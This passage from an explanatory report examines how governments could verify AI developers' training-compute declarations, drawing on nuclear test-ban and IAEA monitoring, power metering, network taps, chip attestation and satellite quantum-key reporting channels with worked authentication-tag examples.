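If a regulator installed its own measuring device in the data centre, a developer would have good reason to worry that the device could leak secrets through its signatures. The device might need to see quite a lot to report a single total. Simmons says the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. At one signature a second and one byte per parameter, leaking a model with 500 billion parameters would take more than 600 years. But a single signature could reveal the model's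 size, the number of training tokens and a few settings from the training recipe, which would be useful to a competitor.

Choosing the right signature scheme only deals with hidden messages. The developer might also object to something in the readable part. *Novel Authentication* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a "Red Box" for monitoring nuclear warheads that signs the data and then gives it to the host for review. The host can redact the data if necessary, and the monitor can still be confident that what it receives is authentic. Daley wants something similar for AI, which he calls "filterability", meaning that the inspected party can verify what a monitoring channel collected, kept and disclosed. He considers it conjecture that this would work for frontier compute against a hostile state.

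### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force. Only 35 of the 44 countries that must ratify it had done so by August 2025, according to the *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) from the CTBTO, the treaty's preparatory organisation in Vienna. The CTBTO has nevertheless built most of the monitoring system and runs it provisionally, on a 2025 budget of $139 million.

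The full system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 certified stations at the end of 2025 and eight more that are installed but not yet certified. The table lists those counts with the 2024 figures for data availability, which is roughly the share of expected data that arrived.

| Station type | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Data availability, 2024 |
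|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 87.82% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84.14% |
| Hydroacoustic (underwater sound) | 11 | 11 | 84.52% |
| Infrasound (very low-pitched sound in air) | 60 | 54 | 97.54% |
| Radionuclide (radioactive particles) | 80 | 73 | 95.53% |

Some radionuclide stations also have equipment for detecting radioactive gases, which achieved 87.32%.

On average, a primary seismic station loses the equivalent of about 44 days of data a year. Power cuts and worn-out equipment are common, so a gap is weak evidence of cheating. The network can tolerate gaps because a sizeable explosion registers at several stations. A compute channel would usually have only one source for each training run, so a missing report would be much harder to interpret.

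The stations use digital signatures, which Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended for monitoring by many countries. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) describes how a Sandia team signed data at an air-sampling station and verified it at a data centre. The team also authenticated commands sent to the station, including one that changed its keys. Without that authentication, an impostor could have replaced the keys and then signed any data they chose.

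In a 2022 training course, the CTBTO taught station operators to generate their own key pairs and request certificates, which link a public key to a particular station. This differs greatly from Simmons's chain of mutually untrusted devices. If an operator worked for the host and could copy the private key, the signature would show only that nobody had altered the data after they left the station. Catching a dishonest operator would depend on tamper detection and other stations.

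Signed data then travel to Vienna over a closed network of satellite, land and broadband links. By 2008 the network had satellite terminals at more than 210 sites, according to the CTBTO's *Migration of Global Communications Infrastructure complete*. In 2025 it carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day and was available 96.6% of the time, against a target of 99.5%. The CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites; excluding those sites, availability was 99.60%. The CTBTO passes both the raw data and its own analyses to the member states.

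The satellites in this network do a much simpler job than Micius. They carry data that the stations have already signed, so nobody has to trust them with a signing key. This is an argument for using ordinary communications satellites, or none, in a compute channel.

The division of costs may also be worth copying. According to the CTBTO, host countries pay to run the auxiliary seismic stations, while the organisation pays to authenticate their data and send them to Vienna. The members who rely on the data therefore pay for the authentication that makes them believable.

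### Declarations and seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, a job closer to checking compute declarations. Countries declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and keep the facilities under surveillance. Between visits, the agency leaves cameras and radiation detectors running, along with seals that show whether anyone has opened containers or equipment. Some of these devices transmit their data to the agency, and inspectors collect the rest.

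The IAEA does not treat any single source of information as sufficient. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, sorts the agency's information into what countries declare, what the agency collects in the field, and everything else, such as news reports and information from other governments. Krawec argues that the system works because analysts compare these against one another. The AI equivalent of a nuclear inventory would be a confidential list of the hardware in each data centre. Krawec rates the near-term feasibility of such a list as low because no international body has the power to demand one.

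The IAEA's worst failures involved undeclared facilities. Its older inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Baker notes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Seals only help in buildings that inspectors know about, and a channel for reporting training compute would likewise miss any computing cluster that nobody had declared.

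Baker also finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. This suggests that a modest reporting channel could grow into a stronger system, provided that governments treat it as a start.

### What a compute channel needs

The nuclear cases suggest all of the following requirements except keeping the report secret from outsiders, which the seismic stations did not need.

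1. Only the developer can produce a report that passes as its own. The regulator, the foreign government and the channel's operator must all be unable to forge one.
2. The developer and its home government can read the whole report before it leaves the country. The format and signature scheme should leave no free choices in which a device could hide data.
3. A reader can prove to a third party what the developer reported, even if the developer later disowns it.
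4. Competitors and other outsiders cannot read the report.
5. Every authorised reader gets the same version.
6. A missing report is noticeable, and the parties have agreed in advance how long to wait and what to do next. Reporting on a fixed schedule would help, and it would also avoid revealing when a large run had taken place.
7. Each party relies only on equipment that it built or had a fair chance to inspect.
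8. The report arrives early enough to act on. Daley warns that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model provides information, not a warning.

Keys from a satellite could keep outsiders from reading or altering a report. But most of the requirements concern insiders, who would hold the same keys.

### Where the comparison fails

A seismometer measures the event itself. An underground explosion shakes the ground whether or not the host country wants to report it, and the waves reach instruments in other countries. Simmons could therefore assume a working data acquisition system and study only what might happen to the data afterwards. Under that assumption, a signature on a seismic recording shows what the instrument recorded. A compute declaration does not justify the same assumption, because an employee of the developer decides which operations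 to count, adds them up and signs the total, so the signature shows only what the developer claimed.

The IAEA also starts from declarations, but its inspectors can measure the material. Uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and emit radiation, which Baker says makes them unusually easy to track. A chip that has performed 10^20 operations looks like one that has performed none. Unless sensors or the chips record the computation as it happens, an inspector who arrives after the run has little to measure.

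The political comparison is also weak. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. Daley points out that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead in AI would have no comparable reason to accept monitoring, no matter how trustworthy the channel was.

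## Tying the declared figure to what the chips did

A signed and encrypted report can still contain a false figure. To make the figure believable, someone has to connect it to physical facts about the chips, mostly during the training run.

### What to put in the declaration

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's computing to the US government twice a year. It calculates the total as

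compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak rate that a chip achieves. It stays below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second and averages 40% utilisation:

10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 × 20,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

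At 30% utilisation the total would be 4.7 × 10^25, and at 50% it would be 7.8 × 10^25. All three totals are above the European threshold and below the American one, so the uncertainty makes no difference under those laws. But if two governments had agreed on a limit of 5 × 10^25, the run would exceed it at 40% utilisation and comply at 32%. Inspectors could count the chips, look up their peak rate and establish the dates, but they could not see the utilisation.

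The model's size and the number of training tokens give a second estimate of the total. If the model has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb also gives 6.2 × 10^25. A developer that wanted to lie would have to change several numbers and keep them consistent.

The two calculations can disagree even when the developer is honest. Training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, because that can be faster than fetching them from memory. The rule of thumb counts each operation once, while a counter on the chip would include the repeats. Repeating the whole first pass through the model would add two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, raising the total by a third. The developer therefore has to state which count the declaration uses.

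There is no standard format, but the formula and the checks described below suggest these contents:

| Item | In the example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identity | A unique number, plus the number of any earlier run it builds on | Spot duplicates and add up the stages of one model |
| Chips | 20,000 of a named type, with their location | Look up the peak rate and send inspectors |
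| Dates | Start, end and interruptions | Calculate the active time |
| Utilisation | 40%, not counting repeated operations | Compare it with similar runs |
| Total | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with a list of what it includes | Compare it with the legal threshold |
| Hashes | Fingerprints of the code, data, logs and saved copies of the model | Demand the originals later and check that they match |

The hashes stand in for records that are too large and too secret to send. A hash sent after the run shows only that the records haven't changed since then, and the developer may have had weeks to prepare false ones. If the developer has to send a hash every day, it must commit each day to the version of events it will defend later. Ninety daily hashes of 256 bits would take up only 2,880 bytes.

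### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, says a verifier has to check both that the declared computing is what the developer says it is and that no large-scale computing has gone undeclared.

Each half covers two cases. A declaration can be false, or it can accurately describe something the rules forbid. Undeclared work can run on chips the verifier knows about or in a data centre it doesn't know about. In the example, the verifier would have to confirm that the run really took 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP and that this was within the limit. It would also have to rule out both another run on the same 20,000 chips and a second cluster somewhere else. A cheat needs a gap in only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest of them.

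Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. In principle, each could answer all of these questions without the others.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Attackers may break them, and a fix could mean replacing the chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
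| Analogue sensors | Power draw and other physical measurements, combined with re-run samples | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Loyal staff may stay silent |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work need little new technology, and they can help check compute totals because staff who have never seen the declared figure may still know that a run lasted 120 days rather than 90. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees compare what they know with the declaration, in private meetings at a building the verifier controls. The developer would have to send staff there regularly, so that a visit would not mark anyone out as an informer.

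A large project has many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Witnesses will provide less protection as AI systems take over more of the engineering, although people may still have to build and maintain the data centres.

### Accounting for the chip-hours

In compute accounting, the verifier measures how much computing the chips could have done and asks the developer to explain nearly all of it.

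The 20,000 chips in the example provide 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days. Electricity meters on the servers could confirm this, with cameras and seals to reveal tampering. The verifier then works out how many of those hours the declared work would need if the developer were efficient:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best realistic utilisation)

According to Baker and colleagues, developers commonly reach about 50% utilisation in training. At that rate, each chip-hour yields 1.8 × 10^18 operations. The table compares an honest declaration with one that reports less than half the true figure.

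| Declaration | Total declared | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 3.0 × 10^25 | 16.7 million | 26.5 million |
| Honest | 6.2 × 10^25 | 34.6 million | 8.6 million |

The false declaration leaves 61% of the chip-hours unexplained, which ought to start an investigation. But the honest one also leaves 20% unexplained, because the developer reached 40% utilisation instead of 50%. Those hours would be enough for a hidden run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. From the accounts alone, no one could tell such a run from ordinary inefficiency.

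Baker and colleagues acknowledge that utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software. They suggest modelling the best utilisation achievable for each kind of work and, if necessary, helping developers to reach it. Rival governments may be reluctant to give this help, since they would be improving each other's AI programmes.

Still, if a dishonest developer understates one run, the accounts leave it with chip-hours to explain, so it has to claim that other work used them. The verifier can then ask for evidence of that work.

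### What a power meter can show

If each chip in the example drew 700 watts, the run would use about 30 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A meter reading of 60 gigawatt-hours would suggest that the developer used more chips than it declared, or used them for longer. A reading of 30 would be consistent with the declaration, but also with many other uses of the same chips.

To turn energy into a count of operations, the verifier has to know how many operations the chips perform per unit of energy. That depends on the type of arithmetic, how much data the chips move, their clock speed and their temperature. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, throughput varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day.

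*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computing a power record fails to rule out, as a fraction of the machines' declared capacity. In measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips, the fraction was 1.16 in the worst case, so hidden work larger than the entire declared capacity could not be ruled out. It fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work. The chips in the example have a capacity of about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. If the 0.059 fraction applied to them, about 9 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden work would still be possible, just under the European threshold.

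Power readings are much better at showing whether training is happening. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm that training produces as thousands of chips work in step. In simulated data-centre readings, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective of eight concealment techniques hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, this kind of concealment also required 93 to 267% more compute to get an equally good model.

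*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a sensor that measures the current flowing into a chip. The researchers recorded the chip doing permitted work and then looked for anything different. They flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training they had tried to disguise. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a rate that would produce about 245 over a 90-day run. If the recording of permitted work was corrupt, the monitor could miss hidden training without any warning, so the verifier would need to supervise how that recording is made.

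These results would be most useful for enforcing a rule that a data centre may run models but not train them. A developer that declares its compute already admits to training, and the dispute is about how much it did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates facility-wide power metering as usable now, but only for coarse detection, because a meter alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

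### Re-running samples of the work

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. A verifier can pick two consecutive checkpoints at random, retrain from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the later one. By counting the operations during this rerun, the verifier also gets a compute figure that doesn't depend on the developer's claim about utilisation.

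Suppose checkpoints divide the run in the example into 1,000 equal segments. If the records are false in 10% of them, a verifier that re-runs 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one false segment. The re-runs would take 3% of the original compute, equivalent to 600 chips for 90 days. If the records are false in only 1% of the segments, the chance falls to 26%, which is tolerable when the only concern is a large error in the total.

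Re-running a false segment also exposes it only if the results don't match the records, and a developer might construct records that reproduce correctly even though the claimed training never took place. Baker and colleagues list constraints that would make this harder. The developer could be required to start from random settings that the verifier can confirm and to present the training data in a verifiably random order. The verifier could test whether each checkpoint shows memorisation of the most recent training data, as a real one should. Researchers have tried some of these checks, but only in limited experiments. Randomising the order doesn't work when the model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning.

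The re-run also needs a site both sides can accept, because the verifier can't trust the developer's computers and the developer won't hand its model to the verifier. Baker and colleagues propose a small facility where the verifier supplies and operates the machines, while the developer controls everything that leaves the building, including the operators' storage devices. The developer can let large amounts of secret data in because only a short result gets out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

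### Taps that commit the evidence first

A re-run checks what the developer hands over, but the developer chooses what to record. A network tap would make its own record of the data entering and leaving a group of servers.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, separates collecting this evidence from judging it. The tap hashes everything that passes and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the developer keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to bring the matching data into a sealed computing environment inside its own data centre. There, computers belonging to each side repeat the work and compare their answers.

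If the developer can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the repeated work gives a different result, the cause could be a false statement or a technical fault, so the two sides investigate. If the two sides' computers give different answers, no result is released from the room.

The developer has to commit to its data before it knows what the verifier will examine or what software the verifier will use. The verifier can re-examine old evidence when its methods improve. It also needs relatively few checks. If 300 random checks all come back clean, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the records are false, no matter how large the data centre is.

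The developer would worry about a foreign device on its network, as the hosts of seismic stations did. The draft proposes splitting the tap's outgoing fibre so that the developer receives an exact copy of everything the tap sends. The developer can compute the same hashes itself and confirm that they match. Equipment under the developer's control then retransmits the signal, which removes any information hidden in its timing or in the light. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the developer passed on the right hashes. A splitter is two or more strands of glass fused together, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope, which is far easier than proving that a chip has no hidden functions.

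Training is harder to monitor in this way than the use of a finished model. When a model answers questions, the important data pass through a narrow connection to the outside world. During training, thousands of chips exchange enormous amounts of data among themselves, so the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit or sample the much faster links inside it. In the discussion below the draft, its author suggests verifying the use of models first and relying on audits of finished models until training can be verified too.

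One commenter there also pointed out that frequent false alarms would lead the verifier to ignore alarms, so a cheating developer would have less to fear from a real one. The draft doesn't specify a procedure for investigating alarms, but it says the two sides would have to agree on one in advance.

The draft also questions the value of checking total compute, because officials can learn little from a total about whether a developer used an approved model for an approved purpose. That criticism is fair if governments want to regulate uses, but to enforce a law with a compute threshold, officials need to know the total.

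Another of its open questions is how to protect the link that carries hashes from the data centre to the verifier, and where the verifier should be. An independent reporting channel is one possible answer. A tap would produce far too many hashes to send by satellite, but the developer or the tap could combine each day's hashes into one and send that.

Engineers are still developing the hardware. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (June 2026) published a design for a device that combines a tap with protection against hidden signals in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They estimated that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

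Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects under way in mid-2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines taps with recomputation on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The recomputation method was designed to check the outputs of a model in use, so a successful pilot would not yet show how to verify a training total. The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes.

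### Chips that report on themselves

A chip could also record what it has run and sign a statement about it, which is called attestation. Attestation relies on secure boot, which should prevent the chip from starting with unapproved system software. If the chip also holds a private key that its owner can't read, the approved software can sign a certificate listing the code and data used in a training run. It could probably report the number of operations too, which would establish the chip's utilisation.

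Baker and colleagues think chip features could eventually give the smallest margin of error of any method. Some of the technology already exists. NVIDIA and other companies sell chips that can process encrypted data without revealing it to the operator, and the UK AI Security Institute used similar features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Developers have also released a limited version of signed training certificates as open-source software.

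However, companies mostly designed these features for customers who trust the chip's maker. Under a treaty, a government could pressure the manufacturer, own the data centre and employ skilled attackers. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, current chips aren't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the private key. Anyone who got the key could sign false records that looked genuine. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these security technologies in 2024.

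Manufacturers can't repair most hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Attestation is therefore more promising for future chips than for the ones developers already own.

### Inspectors in place of missing technology

Much of this isn't ready. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. The 2026 pilots show some progress, but one rack of servers is a much easier test than a frontier data centre run by a hostile government.

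Scher and Thiergart reply that physical access can often substitute for technology. An inspector can count chips instead of relying on each chip to report its location, and can install cameras to make sure nobody moves them. Verifiers could also get temporary access to a developer's code, which would show them what permitted work looks like on a power meter. MIRI believes inspections could start almost immediately.

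This answer is convincing for part of the formula. In the example, inspectors could establish the number of chips and their peak rate, and meters could show how long they ran. The maximum possible compute would then be 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and a developer who claimed to have stayed under 10^25 would have to declare a utilisation of 6.4% or less. But an inspector can't see whether the chips are running at 30% or 50% utilisation. Checking that still requires trustworthy logs or a repeat of the work.

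Physical access is also politically difficult. The Soviet Union and the United States could not agree whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, and AI inspectors might have to visit often. They would also have to find the right buildings. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onward, because developers may be able to spread a large run over many smaller data centres. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* leaves hidden data centres out of its design and describes the solutions as more political than technical.

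The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It finds that, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would need major investment. This contradicts Scher and Thiergart's assessment less than it seems to, since both depend on how much money and access governments are willing to provide.

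The idea has supporters in both China and the United States, whose rivalry makes it necessary. On 24 November 2026, researchers from those two countries and Britain published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It discusses three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections and interviews seem to belong to the first group, cryptographic proofs to the second, and taps, meters and chip features to the third. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that both China and the United States can accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

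In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in China, argues that modern cryptography can show an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. It can, but such proofs are still very slow to produce for large models. A system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters, a calculation the same chip could do in under a second. A verifier could use such proofs for a few samples, but not for a whole training run of 20 trillion tokens.

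Developers can start sending hashes of their logs before better methods are available. If they commit to complete records now, verifiers can examine those records years later with tools that don't exist yet, and a developer falsifying a run would have to guess what those tools will detect.

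## Building the message and the record

Suppose the developer with 20,000 chips has agreed to send its regulator a full report every week and a short status message every hour during its 90-day run. Nobody has published a format for either, so the sizes here are assumptions: 10 kilobytes for a report, enough for a few pages of text and hashes, and 64 bytes for a status message.

The satellite is used only to supply key in advance. The encrypted report can then travel over the internet or any other network, because someone who copies it on the way learns nothing from it.

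### From the data centre to the regulator

At the end of the week, the developer's staff fill in the compute used so far, the chips, the dates, the utilisation and the hashes of the logs. Their software pads the file to exactly 10,240 bytes so that its length reveals nothing about its contents, and the developer signs it. Anyone who must check that the report contains no secrets can read it at this stage.

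The software then takes the next 81,920 bits of stored key and XORs them with the report. It adds a short unencrypted header in front, with the message number and the place in the key where the regulator should start. Without this header, one lost message would leave the two sides using different parts of the key. The software then adds an authentication tag at the end that covers both the header and the encrypted report. The regulator checks the tag, decrypts the report, checks the signature and returns a signed receipt. Both sides delete the key they have used.

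The key also has to get from the ground station to the data centre. A portable station on the data centre's roof would solve this. Otherwise the key needs a protected link, like the fibre between Xinglong and Beijing, which has six trusted relays.

### Tags that a forger has to guess

A one-time pad does not stop someone from flipping bits in the message, so the tag must prevent this. Users of quantum keys normally choose a Wegman-Carter tag, named after Mark Wegman and Lawrence Carter. Like the pad, this tag is unconditionally secure, the term used in *Lightweight authentication for quantum key distribution* (Kiktenko, Malyshev and colleagues, 2019) for protection that holds however much computing power the forger has.

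One way to compute the tag is to split the message into blocks, treat them as numbers m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on, and work out

tag = m₁k + m₂k² + m₃k³ + … + r

Here k and r are both secret key. The sender keeps k for many messages but uses a new r each time.

Take a report with three blocks: 6 units of compute, 20 thousand chips and 90 days. To keep the numbers small, do all the arithmetic mod 101. If k = 7 and r = 12, then

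6 × 7 + 20 × 7² + 90 × 7³ = 31,892, which leaves a remainder of 77

tag = 77 + 12 = 89

Someone who wants to change the 6 to a 3 has to lower the tag by 3k, which requires knowing k. The tag doesn't reveal k, because for each of its 101 possible values there is exactly one r that gives 89. The forger can only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right. Changing all three blocks at once can improve the odds a little, because the necessary change in the tag is then a cubic expression in k. A cubic equation can have three solutions, so a single guess at the change may be right for up to three values of k.

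Real tags use 128-bit blocks and a number system with 2^128 elements, in which adding is the same as XOR. A 10-kilobyte report has 640 blocks, so the equation has at most about 640 solutions, and a forgery succeeds with a probability of at most about

640 / 2^128 ≈ 2 × 10^−36

Kiktenko and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for their own polynomial hash, which they combine with a second hash to get shorter tags.

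The bound holds only if the developer uses a new r for each report. Suppose the developer corrected 90 days to 91 and sent the report again with the same r. The new tag would be 28, which differs from the old one by 40 (mod 101). The forger knows that this difference must equal k³. Only 7 has a cube of 40 mod 101, so k must be 7.

Keeping k is less obviously safe. *Key recycling in authentication* (2012) pointed out that Wegman and Carter's original proof left open whether their scheme remained secure as part of QKD. Kiktenko and colleagues rely on a later proof that it does, with a risk that grows at most in proportion to the number of messages. Ten years of weekly reports and hourly status messages would come to about 88,000 messages, with a total risk below 2 × 10^−31.

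Each tag therefore uses up 128 bits of key, no matter how long the message is. The satellite and the station also need tags for their radio messages to each other, but according to Kiktenko and colleagues, those tags use less than 1% of the key that QKD produces.

Most internet software generates r with a cipher, which saves even the 128 bits. *Stronger Security Bounds for Wegman-Carter-Shoup Authenticators* proves that several leading designs of this kind are secure for up to 2^64 messages. Those tags are only as strong as the cipher, whereas the security of a tag with a fresh random r depends only on the secrecy of the key.

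### A week's supply of key

| Use | Key needed (bits) |
|---|---|
| Encrypting one 10-kilobyte report | 81,920 |
| Encrypting 168 status messages of 64 bytes | 86,016 |
| 169 tags of 128 bits | 21,632 |
| Total for the week | 189,568 |

The poorest Micius pass in the 2017 tables gave 61,000 bits, so the developer would need four like it every week. Jinan-1's best pass gave 1.07 million bits, enough for more than five weeks. Stellenbosch University (2025), whose ground station received that key, credits clear skies and low humidity for the record. The key rate also falls with distance. In reasonably good weather, Liao and colleagues routinely got about 9 kilobits of sifted key per second from Micius at 600 km, but only 3 at 1,000 km.

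Encrypting the status messages uses nearly nine-tenths of the key bits. Without encryption, the developer would need only about 104,000 bits a week, but outsiders could see when a large run began and how it was going. The developer hides this by sending an encrypted message of the same size every hour, whether or not anything is happening.

The regulator's station needs more key than a developer's because it needs a separate supply for each developer. With five developers, it would use about 950,000 bits a week. Delivering that much would take 16 poor passes, and Micius comes over only once a night. The upgraded satellite's maximum, which *Application and Development of QKD-Based Quantum Secure Communication* gives as 36 megabits a week, would be enough for about 190 developers on this budget.

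A foreign government that reads the same reports would need another 190,000 bits of key a week at its own station. The developer wouldn't need any more, because the satellite can give all three parties the same key.

### Storing key for cloudy nights

The published experiments don't include the share of nights lost to cloud, so the size of the reserve has to be based on a guess. Suppose a station can use 40% of nights, and each night's weather is independent of the others. The chance that any given 14 nights are all cloudy is then 0.6^14, or about 1 in 1,300, and a cloudy spell that long would occur about once every nine years.

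In practice, cloudy nights cluster and some places have a rainy season, so a reserve of 30 days looks more sensible. It would take about 812,000 bits, or 102 kilobytes, which one excellent Jinan-1 pass could supply. The same reserve would take 14 poor Micius passes, in addition to the passes needed for each week's messages.

A reserve can cover a temporary shortfall but not a permanent one. At 61,000 bits a pass and 2.8 usable nights a week, the station would collect about 171,000 bits a week and use 190,000. A full reserve would mask the shortfall for about ten months and then run out. At the lowest yield that Li and colleagues list for Jinan-1, about 263,000 bits a pass, the station would collect nearly four times what the developer needs in the same weather.

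The two ground stations don't need clear skies on the same night, but their shared key is only as long as the shorter of their individual keys. If cloud over the regulator's station keeps its key short, clear skies over the developer's station won't make the shared key longer.

When the reserve of key runs low, the developer could switch to the method that the Chinese and Austrian academies used for their video call, AES with frequently changed keys. Using a new 128-bit AES key for each message, plus the usual tags, would reduce the key needed each week to about 43,000 bits, less than one poor satellite pass supplies. The encryption would then be secure only if nobody can break AES, which is a small concession. This may be better than keeping a very large reserve, because all the stored key must stay secret until both sides use it.

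### Two kinds of tamper evidence

People often call QKD tamper-evident, and that is true of the key while the satellite and the station are making it. *Security aspects of the Authentication used in Quantum Cryptography* gives two signs of an eavesdropper: a high error rate among the photons, or a failed authentication check on the ordinary channel. In either case, the two sides throw the key away. They haven't encrypted anything with it yet, so they lose only that satellite pass.

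None of this protects the report. Once the key is on a disk, it is an ordinary file that someone can copy without altering it. The regulator's staff can also edit a report after decrypting it, and the error rate from the night the satellite delivered the key would not reveal the edit.

The error rate is also poor evidence for anyone who wasn't there. The operators see it on a screen, but a foreign government has to take their word for it. Moonlight can raise the rate as much as a spy can, and a high reading doesn't identify who caused it.

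A record of compute reports needs evidence that lasts for years, that people outside the original exchange can check, and that identifies whoever changed the record. Signatures and hashes, unlike photons, can provide this evidence.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree

Suppose the developer reports six units of compute. The regulator wants its country's developers to appear to be within the limit, so it shows a foreign government a report of three units with the tag 68. The developer protests that it sent six units, with the tag 89.

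Both tags are valid. The regulator knows that k = 7 and r = 12, so it can compute the correct tag for any report, and 68 is the correct tag for three units. The foreign government can't tell which report is genuine even if it holds the key, because both tags match the key.

The encrypted message can't prove what the developer reported either. In the earlier four-bit example, the developer sent 1101, which decrypts to eleven with the key 0110. Someone who claimed that the key was 1110 could decrypt the same message to 0011, which is three. This ambiguity keeps the report secret, but it also means that the developer has to sign the readable version before encrypting it. The record should hold a hash of that version too.

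*Equivocation-resistant multiparty digital signature for quantum networks* (Grasselli, Russo and colleagues, 2025) defines the two kinds of cheating that a signature must prevent. In a forgery, a reader makes up a document and a third party accepts it as the sender's. In a repudiation, the sender gets the third party to reject a document that the reader had accepted. A tag made with a shared key prevents neither, because the regulator can forge a report and the developer can disown a real one by accusing the regulator of forging it.

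An ordinary digital signature prevents both, as long as everyone agrees which public key belongs to the developer. The developer could still say that someone had stolen its private key. A dated record makes this excuse less convincing if the developer first mentioned the theft after its compute report became embarrassing.

Shared keys can produce something like a signature if no reader starts with the whole key. In one scheme that Grasselli and colleagues analyse, the developer's key is the XOR of two other keys, and the regulator and the foreign government would hold one each. The developer signs the report with its own key. The regulator forwards the report, the signature and its key to the foreign government, which reveals its own key only after receiving them. The regulator can therefore work out the developer's key only after committing itself to the report and signature it received.

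With 128-bit hashes, each signature would use 384 bits of the developer's key, a tiny fraction of what encrypting the report would use. Unlike the k in a Wegman-Carter tag, the hash function has to be new each time, because the regulator learns it while checking the signature. Grasselli and colleagues show that reusing part of it would let a dishonest reader forge the next report with certainty.

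When a report has more readers, dishonest ones can pass on altered copies, so the honest ones judge different documents. Grasselli and colleagues, who work for the Italian company Leonardo and have filed for a patent, designed a protocol that prevents this. On a quantum network in Rome, it signed 13 one-megabit documents a second for five parties, far faster than any regulator would need.

But these schemes have a serious drawback for compute reports. Only parties that already hold suitable keys can check the signature, so a court or a government that joined the agreement later could not check it. A satellite that supplied all the keys could also forge the signatures. A public-key signature seems better for settling disputes.

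### Numbers and chained hashes

A signature protects one report. Protecting the whole series takes a record in which deletions and substitutions also show.

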